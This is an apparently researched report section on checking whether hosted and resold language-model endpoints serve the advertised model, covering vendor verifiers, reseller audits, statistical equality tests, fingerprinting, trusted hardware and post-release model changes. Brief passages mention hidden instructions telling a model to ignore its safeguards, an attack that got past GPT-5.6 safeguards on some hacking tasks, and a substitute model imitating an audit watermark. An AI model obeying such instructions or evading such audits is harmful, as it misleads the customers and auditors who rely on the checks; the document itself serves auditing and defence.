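Moonshot's pass mark for F1 was 73%, slightly below what its official service scores when compared with itself. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, the average F1 was 76% and the lowest was 75.8%. Runs differ because the test samples tokens at random and many requests leave it unclear whether a tool is needed. If two runs each make 1,958 calls, an F1 of 76% means that about 1,490 of the calls match and the runs differ on about 940 of the 4,000 requests. A perfect copy of the official service should therefore score about 76%, and Moonshot allowed three more points for differences it considered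 acceptable.

A useless host that called a tool in response to every request would also score 66%, because it would match all 1,958 official calls, so 66% is effectively the bottom of the scale. Chutes called a tool for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests and scored 68.1%, barely above that floor. Novita also failed, but its 72.2% is much closer to the pass mark than to the floor.

The measures can also disagree. For an earlier model, Kimi K2 0905, every tool call from Groq had the right form, but Groq's F1 was only 69.5%. The pass mark was 80%, and the official service averaged 84% when compared with itself. Four other hosts passed on F1, but only 72% to 73% of their calls were valid. Unmodified copies of vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73% on the same measure. The four hosts may have been running standard software without anything like the Enforcer, which would explain their scores without any fault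 in the weights.

Schema accuracy matters more as tasks get longer. If 87% of an assistant's calls are valid and errors are independent, a task that needs ten calls has a 25% chance of running without an error. At 99%, the chance is 90%. Software that detects invalid calls and retries them will do better, but each retry takes time and uses tokens.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests by selling access to Kimi, and it also decides what counts as correct. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way to choose between hosts and also promotes the official service. But several rivals got perfect schema scores, and outsiders can check the results. Moonshot published the code and half of the requests, and EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the test in an independent toolkit, runs those 2,000 requests against any endpoint. However,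 a host could tune its service to the published requests.

In 2026, Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is in its reasoning mode. But gaps between official and outside services also turned up in a public benchmark, and Moonshot found them to be widespread. The new test has six parts:

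| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Cache faults and quantization damage in long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | The timing and form of tool calls |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks |

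A host must pass the first check before moving on to the benchmarks. These include the mathematics contest AIME because short tests can miss damage that builds up over a long answer, which is consistent with the calculation for 2,000-token outputs. Moonshot has not published the programming check because it depends on a separate test environment. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each.

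### Hosts on the open market

Customers may notice differences between hosts before they look at answer quality. Li and colleagues found that most list prices were close to the official ones, but speed varied much more. In their comparison of about a million requests for DeepSeek-V3.2, spreading requests over several hosts produced about 90% more tokens per second than the official service. Some hosts handled over a million calls and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic were slow on nearly 5%. The routing company behind the study has not published its threshold for "slow".

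Input limits, error handling and supported request formats also varied. In addition to the empty replies marked as successful, some hosts sent error messages under a success code or reported their own faults as errors in the customer's request. On average, 12 of the 18 hosts that Li and colleagues checked supported a given model through OpenAI's request format, but fewer than four did so through Anthropic's. An assistant built for Anthropic's format may therefore have few other hosts to move to, however well those hosts run the weights.

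Gao and colleagues' Token Arena benchmark compared answers from the 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B in May 2026. Scores on a programming test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%, and a combined quality score ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. The paper's figures for AIME 2025 are inconsistent. The introduction gives a gap of 12.5 points, but scores in the results table range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5. The smaller figure is safer to use because the table shows the scores behind it. The contest has 30 questions, so 9.5 points is about three questions.

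Precision accounted for nearly all of this gap. Thirteen endpoints ran at 16 bits and on average matched the reference, a 16-bit endpoint at the host Cerebras. The other six ran in FP8 or had names such as "Turbo", and they averaged 9.0 points lower on AIME and 5.5 lower on another mathematics test. Gao and colleagues present this as a way to detect undisclosed quantization, but the hosts had labelled these endpoints themselves. It is encouraging that the method can pick out openly quantized endpoints, but the result doesn't show that any host was hiding quantization.

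Comparing the best and worst of 19 endpoints also exaggerates the differences. Even if all 19 were identical, a random error of one point in each score would typically put the highest and lowest 3.7 points apart. The averages for the two groups are better evidence than the range, because errors in single scores tend to cancel out when averaged.

More recent figures from another source support the view that many hosts match the original. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, in its edition from late October 2026, compares 15 hosts on tool calling, difficult academic questions and long documents. It expresses each host's accuracy as a percentage of a reference endpoint's:

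| Accuracy relative to the reference | Hosts |
|---|---|
| 97% to 104% | Amazon Bedrock, Azure, Baseten, CoreWeave, Crusoe, DeepInfra, Nebius, Parasail, SambaNova, Scaleway |
| 90% to 93% | Cerebras, Groq, Novita |
| 78% to 81% | Google Vertex, Together |

Amazon's 104% shows that these numbers are noisy, since a host can hardly run the model better than a sound reference does. Of the 13 hosts with comparable figures, 12 also scored one to six points higher than in the previous month's edition, *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. Nearly every host is unlikely to have improved in the same month, and a more plausible explanation is that Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index. A difference of three or four points between hosts is therefore weak evidence that one is better. However, Google Vertex and Together were at the bottom both times, at 72% and 77% in September,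 and noise of this size can't explain a gap of about 20 points.

Which hosts match also depends on the test. Gao and colleagues found no loss in mathematics for a group that included Groq, Cerebras and Together's standard endpoint. In August 2025, after hosts had made their first fixes, all three scored 93.3% on AIME in the chart that Willison reproduced. But all three fell short on the later index, which includes tool calls and long documents. The hosts may have changed their services in the meantime, but a host can also do well on one kind of task and badly on another. The engineer's copy of Kimi K2 could have passed a mathematics test with a correct prompt and still thrown away valid tool calls.

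Price was a poor guide to accuracy. CoreWeave was the cheapest of the 15 hosts, at about 7 cents per task, and matched the reference. Together charged 35 cents and reached 81%. So a buyer who tests a model through one host and deploys it through a cheaper one won't necessarily lose accuracy.

Most of these hosts would be good enough for the firm that expects 95 correct answers out of 100 and needs 80. If its accuracy fell in proportion to the index, a host at 90% would give about 86 correct answers, and one at 81% would give about 77. But the firm's questions may not involve tools or long documents, so the index could overstate the loss. To find out, the firm would have to run its own questions on the new host, with the same prompt and every setting specified.

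## Resellers that may serve a different model, and tests that can show it

An unofficial reseller may serve a different model from the one it names, whereas a host that runs published weights badly is still selling the named model. When a customer sends a prompt to an address labelled "GPT-5", the reseller may pass it to OpenAI, pass it on with extra instructions, or send it to a cheaper model. The customer can rarely tell which happened from the reply alone.

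### The audit of shadow APIs

To find resellers that researchers use, Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among the 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same resellers' addresses. When a project contained a new reseller's address, they searched for that too, until they found no more. This produced the 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The true number of papers is probably higher, because the search could not find papers without public code.

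Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H. They chose these because many papers and code projects used them, anyone could sign up, and all three sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint and the matching official service the same prompts, with the same settings where possible, and averaged the results of three runs.

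The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reading, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Other models changed much less when resold. The official and resold versions of GPT-5 mini were both right or both wrong on 92% to 95% of the medical questions.

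On mathematics and science tests, services E, H and A averaged 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 points below the official services, respectively. A's largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40 points lower on AIME 2025 than it did through the official service.

Safety results also differed between resellers and official services. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests in disguised form, and another model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's service and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who tested it through a reseller would have thought Google's model was safer than it was. GPT-5 mini sometimes scored higher through a reseller, though the scores were tiny (0.04 through reseller A and 0.02 on the official service).

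The team used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool, to identify which models were answering. It sends a fixed set of prompts, measures how far the replies are from those of 60 known models, and reports the closest match. In the table, "Far" marks an endpoint whose closest match was the right model, but whose distance from it was more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

| Advertised model | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
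|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | Same |
| GPT-5 mini | Same, far | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same, far | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3 0324 | Same, far | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

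Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and three more were far from the right one.

### Why different behaviour does not prove substitution

The 11 mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a known substitute, and it wrongly flagged the first three as mismatches 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the claimed model would produce about one false alarm. But none of the three endpoints serving the claimed model had added instructions or unusual settings, which might also change a fingerprint.

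The tool is less reliable at identifying which model replaced the original. It always names the closest model on its list, even if the real one isn't there. For GPT-5 at A and E, it named GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model, but the replies were 1.6 to 1.8 times as far from their match as the official GPT-5's were from theirs. Those two endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a much smaller drop than Zhang and colleagues would expect from such a small model. The fingerprints are stronger evidence that these endpoints differed in some way from the official one than that they were running GLM-4.

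Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cheating. H's "GPT-5 mini" looked like GPT-5, but H charged $0.27 per million input tokens and OpenAI charged $1.25 for GPT-5. If H had bought GPT-5 at OpenAI's price, it would have lost money on every request. Either H had a cheaper supply or the tool confused two closely related models. At A and H, DeepSeek-Reasoner looked like DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before it answers. A reseller could cause that by switching off the reasoning.

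The collapse on the medical questions is not evidence of a swap either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers supplied the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. Each reseller agreed with Google's service on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions, and three independent services would be very unlikely to get such similar figures by chance. They may have shared a supplier or mishandled the requests in the same way, but the scores cannot show which.

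A service between the customer and the model can change answers in other ways. *GateScope*, a tool for auditing such services, checks for what *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) calls silent truncation, in which the service drops part of a long conversation or of the reply without telling the customer. Scores can also differ by several points between honest hosts of the same weights because of their software and settings.

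The audit therefore gives strong evidence that many of these endpoints did not reproduce the official services, weaker evidence that some of them ran a different model, and no evidence of what the sellers intended. The results also do not extend to the other 14 services, which could be better or worse. Zhang and colleagues did not pick the three they tested at random, and those three varied a lot. Only four of the 24 endpoints showed no warning sign on any check, and three of those four were at E and none at A.

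A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models at 20 resellers. The researchers wrote questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 could answer but cheaper models often could not. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, and flagged a reseller if its accuracy differed enough from the official service's. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price were flagged for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly.

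A gap of seven to two would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so it is only suggestive. In the earlier audit, price did not predict the loss of accuracy. Three of the cheap resellers in the later study were not flagged, so a low price is a reason to check a service but not proof that something is wrong.

Wu and colleagues caution that a flag does not identify the model. They also found that, for identical requests, five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did, and one of the five billed for the extra tokens. These resellers may be adding long instructions of their own, which could change the answers even without a model swap, or they may be miscounting.

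### Model Equality Testing, step by step

Language models choose tokens at random, so even two samples from the same model will differ. A tester who compares a doubtful endpoint with a trusted one has to decide whether their outputs differ more than chance would produce. Model Equality Testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, does this in five steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts, and use the same settings on both channels.
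2. Collect two samples of outputs, one from a trusted reference and one from the endpoint.
3. Assume that both channels give every output with the same probability. This is the null hypothesis, which the test tries to disprove.
4. Measure the distance between the two samples.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large. This is the p-value. If it falls below a limit set in advance, often 5%, reject the null hypothesis.

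The distance is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two outputs are. If x and x′ are outputs from the reference, y and y′ are outputs from the endpoint, and k is the kernel, then

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The first two averages measure how similar the outputs within each sample are, and the last measures how similar the two samples are to each other. If both samples come from the same model, an output from one should resemble the other sample as much as it resembles its own, so the result should be close to zero.

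Gao, Liang and Guestrin got the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token. Suppose one prompt produces these outputs, and each word is a token:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| the old dog | a small dog |
| the old cat | a small cat |
| the big dog | a big dog |

"The old dog" matches "the old cat" in two positions and "the big dog" in two, while "the old cat" and "the big dog" match in one. The reference sample therefore averages 5/3 matches per pair, as does the endpoint's sample. Comparing each reference output with each endpoint output gives nine pairs with six matches in all, an average of 2/3. The distance is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2.

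To judge whether a distance of 2 is large, the tester can shuffle the six outputs and split them into two new groups of three. There are ten possible splits, including the original. The distances average zero across all ten, and only the original split reaches 2, so the p-value is 1 in 10. The two samples look quite different, but the test does not reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With three outputs on each side, shuffling can never give a p-value below 10%, but with four it could go as low as 1 in 35, or 2.9%.

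Real tests use more prompts and compare outputs only when they answer the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia excerpt for up to 50 tokens, and collected ten outputs per prompt from each channel. They tried the test on copies they quantized or watermarked themselves. Its median power, the rate at which it detected a typical alteration, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals. It caught every swap to an unrelated model, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

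Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success detecting small changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the test caught eight-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, if only one answer in five came from the eight-bit copy, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one serving only the original model.

The Hamming kernel can also miss a complete difference between two channels. Suppose one channel writes "A A" half the time and "B B" the other half, while a second writes "A B" and "B A" equally often. Each channel has an A in each position half the time, so all three averages equal 1 and the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. But the two channels never produce the same output, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Collecting more outputs would not help, because the MMD with this kernel depends only on how often each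 token appears in each position.

A trivial difference in output can make a test much more likely to flag an endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tested a version of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face, whose service left out the space at the start of each reply. This moved every character one place to the left, and the Hamming test flagged the endpoint in every trial. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

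### The 2024 results for Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. They ran Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from both. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

They flagged 11 of the 31: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale had none flagged. Liang co-founded Together, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest. The results are dated and don't show how these companies run their services today.

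The size of the difference was also a poor guide to its cause. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its sample outputs resembled one another more than the reference's did, so Perplexity may have been serving the same model but choosing tokens less randomly.

### Other ways to check an endpoint

Model Equality Testing needs a trusted source of outputs and nothing else. Other methods need more, and detect different things.

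| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from the endpoint and from a trusted source | Most full swaps, fine-tuning, many quantized copies | Small rounding changes, partial swaps |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the endpoint, and the claimed model's weights | Full swaps, fine-tuning, hidden instructions, four-bit copies | Most eight-bit copies |
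| Fingerprinting | Text from the endpoint, and replies from known models | Swaps between known models | Quantization, reduced reasoning |
| Log-probability comparison | Token probabilities, and the weights or an earlier record | Very small changes to the weights | Causes other than the weights look similar |
| Trusted hardware | A cooperating host, suitable chips, a record of the right weights | Any change to the measured weights or software | Changes made after the answer leaves the chip |
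| Marked reasoning summaries | A cooperating host, advance preparation, the text of the summary | Swaps between registered models | A swap that affects only the answer |

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The tester also generates 100 replies to the same prompt on a local copy of the claimed model, then uses that copy to score how unexpected the tokens in every reply are. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. Over 100 prompts, its places in that order should be spread evenly. If they cluster towards one end, the channels differ.

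Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every share of replaced answers, from none to all. For a four-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the rank-based test averaged 0.39 and the Hamming test 0.21. For hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safeguards, the rank-based test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 and the Hamming test 0.75 to 0.82. Neither test could reliably detect eight-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The tester has to run the claimed model locally, so the method works only for open-weight models and could not have checked a reseller of GPT-5.

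Fingerprinting suits closed models better, because the tester can collect reference replies from the official service. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), LLMmap needs only eight prompts to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Newer methods use other traits. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, where each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often a model gives each possible one-token reply to trivial prompts.

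A fingerprint that identifies a model well may not detect changes in how a host runs it. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers, which learn to recognise a model by its style, to tell four models from their eight-bit copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Asking models directly for their size or precision worked even less well, with fewer than 5% of the answers correct.

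A swap can also go unnoticed when the two models have similar benchmark scores. Reseller H's endpoint for GPT-4o mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5 7B. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, nearly the same as GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. But on AIME, it scored 3.3%, while GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

Some services return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and an altered copy gives it 55%, a tester would need many samples to notice the difference from the text alone, but could see it at once in the log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest software-only test. However, the same weights produce slightly different log-probabilities on different chips and serving programs, so testers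 need to know how much variation is normal. Many services also withhold log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

A tester without the weights can compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the average log-probabilities over time. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It can show that an endpoint has changed, but not whether it served the right model to begin with.

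### Evidence from the host

All of these tests infer the model from its behaviour, but trusted hardware can report what a machine has loaded. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs software in isolation and signs a statement of what it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes the basic check, in which the system calculates a digest of the weights and the customer compares it with the digest of the weights they expect. A digest is a short code that will almost certainly be different if even one weight changes.

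This can also work for closed models. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme in which an auditor runs a benchmark on a weight file inside protected hardware and issues a certificate that ties the scores to the file's digest. A customer who later sees the same digest in the host's signed statement knows that the host has loaded the weights the auditor tested, without seeing the weights. The server software that calculates the digest is open source, so outsiders can check that it does this correctly. This is much stronger evidence for the first premise of the transfer argument than similar answers are.

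The slowdown can be modest. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one chip with and without the protection, the protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and 15% fewer with a single request. The greater obstacle is that the host has to take part, and a reseller secretly serving a different model has no reason to.

Even with a willing host, the customer has to trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the method requires the host to use particular graphics chips and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A reseller between the host and the customer could also alter an answer after it left the protected machine, and the customer would need a signature on the answer itself to rule that out.

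A cryptographic proof of inference could, in principle, remove the need to trust the chip. It lets anyone check that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without seeing the weights. But the most efficient full system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes to read the prompt. It also proves a whole-number calculation that only approximates the one a normal server performs. On long texts the two calculations can give different answers, and then an honest host cannot prove its own answer.

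*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that requires less of the host. It watermarks the short summary of reasoning that many reasoning models show the user along with the answer. Before the service opens, an auditor secretly assigns each model a list of favoured tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the favoured tokens in a summary and checks whether the total is normal for the model that the host claims to run.

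They tried this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Set to wrongly accuse an honest host 1% of the time, the test caught on average 99.9% of swaps on mathematics tasks, 100% on programming and 97.5% on general questions. Quantized copies were harder to detect. The test caught over 90% of eight-bit copies of three of the models, but only 3.6% of eight-bit copies of the smallest model on programming tasks. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the detection rate for swaps to 79%. In the worst case, the test accepted 63% of summaries from a substitute model that had learned to imitate the mark.

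The method certifies only the summary. A host could generate the summary with one model and the answer with another, so a genuine mark doesn't show which model wrote the answer. The method also requires the host to install the add-on, so it suits a company that has agreed to an audit better than an anonymous reseller.

### What it means to pass

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro from reseller A passed two tests but scored 40 points lower than Google's own service on the AIME questions. LLMmap found the reseller's replies exactly as close to the known fingerprint as Google's, and Model Equality Testing found no difference between the two services on the same AIME questions. In the trial with known substitutes, Model Equality Testing missed 19% of swaps and LLMmap missed 5%.

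Swaps that affect only some answers are harder to detect, because the rest of the answers are genuine. Wu and colleagues simulated such swaps by mixing official answers with those of a cheaper model. Their test detected the swap 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra, 78% of the time when it supplied half, and every time when it supplied all of them. With a less similar substitute, Claude Haiku 4.5, the test detected the swap every time even when the substitute supplied only a quarter of the answers. These rates are optimistic, because Wu and colleagues had chosen the test questions using the same substitutes.

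*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect partial swaps by examining individual replies. A legitimate difference in settings, such as a higher temperature, tends to change how predictable the whole batch is, while a partial swap leaves most replies normal and makes a few very unlike the claimed model's. The method first adjusts for any shift in the whole batch, then counts the replies that still look unusual.

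All of these methods assume that the reseller handles test prompts the same way as other customers' prompts. A dishonest reseller may handle them differently, and then passing the test is weak evidence of what ordinary customers receive.

A reseller that passes a test can also fail it later. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra went from slightly more accurate than the official service to 25 points less accurate. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how often a flag changes when the service stays the same.

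Passing a test therefore shows only that the test detected no difference on those prompts at that time. The channels could still differ by an unknown amount. The shop that needed its refund assistant's new host to be within 0.1% of the old one would learn almost nothing from a pass based on 250 outputs. For researchers who must use a reseller, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking before the experiment starts, repeating a few of the checks every day or every few thousand requests, and publishing the results with the reseller's address. A researcher who checks only after the experiment cannot tell which model answered the earlier prompts.

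## Models that change after they have been tested

The second premise of the transfer argument is that the model stays the same while it is in use. Unlike a boxed television, a hosted model can change after the test and keep the same name.

Several kinds of change can make an old test result out of date:

- **New weights.** The developer trains the model further and puts the new checkpoint behind the old name.
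- **New instructions or safeguards.** The weights stay the same, but the host edits the system prompt or the filters. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of xAI's model Grok with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
- **Routing.** Software chooses which model answers each request, and its choices change.
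- **Faults.** An error in the serving software or its settings damages the output.
- **Retirement.** The host stops running an old version. Requests for it then fail, or another model answers them.

Developers have good reasons to keep some rules outside the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company puts the rules for when the model must ask before acting in the system message, partly so that it can update them quickly. Filters can also greatly change a test result. Before the release, one attack on GPT-5.6's safeguards succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none.

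Routing can change a service's results even if no model changes. Suppose a service sends 90% of questions to a model that gets 95% of them right and the rest to a smaller model that gets 75% right. Overall, 93% of the answers are correct. If the service sends 40% of questions to the smaller model when it is busy, the figure drops to 87% during those periods.

### The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6

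OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, on July 9, 2026. Four weeks later, it put new versions of Sol and Luna into ordinary ChatGPT conversations under the same names. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex continued to use the July versions. Two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" in different OpenAI products could then get answers from different models. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month.

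According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company tuned a new version of Sol for everyday chat, to give more focused answers with fewer factual mistakes. On financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier chat model it replaced. The new version is available only in ChatGPT's chat, so anyone who tests Sol in Codex is testing a different model from the one chat users get.

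A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. The card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), repeats some of the July tests on Sol:

| Test of Sol | July | August | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 43.5% | 44.14% | 54% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 7.6% | 5.27% | 30% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.7% | 12.55% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.7% | 97.06% | Passed both times |
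| Safe answers, severe biology risks | 94.3% | 95.4% | None given |
| Safe answers, dual-use biology | 91.1% | 94.5% | None given |
| Safe answers, hacking prompts from real use | 98.1% | 99.9% | None given |
| Safe answers, synthetic hacking prompts | 99.8% | 98.2% | None given |

The capability scores barely changed, with a difference of less than one question on the 108 protocol questions. On the safety tests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 1.9% to 0.1% for hacking prompts from real use but rose from 0.2% to 1.8% for synthetic ones. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, so either change could be partly due to chance.

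For other tests, OpenAI relied on a version of the transfer argument. It did not repeat its tests of AI self-improvement, which measure how well a model can do AI research, because the new Sol performed like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations". It ran the hacking tests on near-final checkpoints and reported that no later training had aimed to improve hacking ability. It also skipped a test of whether the model could predict which virus shells would package successfully, because two of the three tests for its highest biological risk level had already come out below their thresholds and OpenAI decides by majority.

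The last decision is sound under OpenAI's rule, since no score on the third test could have changed the outcome. The argument about self-improvement is weaker, because two models can get similar scores on general tests and still differ in a particular ability. The August card gives no new result for VulnLMP, the test OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached the company's highest cyber risk level. It also does not report any repeat of the July tests for misaligned behaviour, or any testing by the outside organisations that examined the July model.

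On everyday safety, OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-5.5 Instant rather than the July Sol. Most results were similar, but the new Sol did worse in long simulated conversations about self-harm. 90.1% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, so its share of unacceptable replies was three times as high. OpenAI built these conversations to be difficult, and its experiments with real users found no increase in bad replies. It plans to investigate why the results differ. Sol also did worse on sexual content, for which OpenAI added a separate filter. The test excluded such filters, so the score doesn't reflect the protection users have.

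Comparing scores from the two cards can be misleading. On a health test for clinicians, Sol scored 60.5 in July and 54.0 in August. At least part of the drop is probably due to Sol reasoning less in August. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and put the health scores beside those of its quick-answer models.

The July card contains two dated notes, one about corrected charts and one about an added set of attack tests. Both record changes to the document, not to the model. Anyone who wants to know what OpenAI tested therefore has to find both cards and work out which version they are using. A researcher who reports results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" should also give the product and the date.

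### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers for reasons unrelated to their training. The company traced the problem to three infrastructure faults, which Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, summarises as follows:

- Requests with short inputs went to servers set up for long ones.
- A wrong setting on some servers caused errors as they generated tokens.
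- A compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes caused the most probable token to be dropped.

According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the faults, the routing error affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on August 5 and 16% at its peak on August 31. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the routing fix to September 4, a month after the error began. The fix was completed on Google's Vertex AI on September 16 and on Amazon Bedrock on September 18. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17. A test on Anthropic's own service in mid-September could therefore have missed a fault that remained at Amazon.

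A fault that affects few requests is hard to notice. Suppose a customer had sent Claude the same 50 questions every day in early August. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, the chance that none of the 50 did on a given day was 0.992^50, or about 67%. On the other days, usually only one request would have gone to the wrong server, and its answer might still have been right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints looked like normal variation at first.

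Some users suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality at busy times to save money. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Outsiders cannot verify this, but the cause makes little difference to a customer whose test results no longer hold. In April 2026, after further complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic again attributed the problems to specific technical causes and told Fortune (2026) that it had released fixes.

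### How often hosted models change

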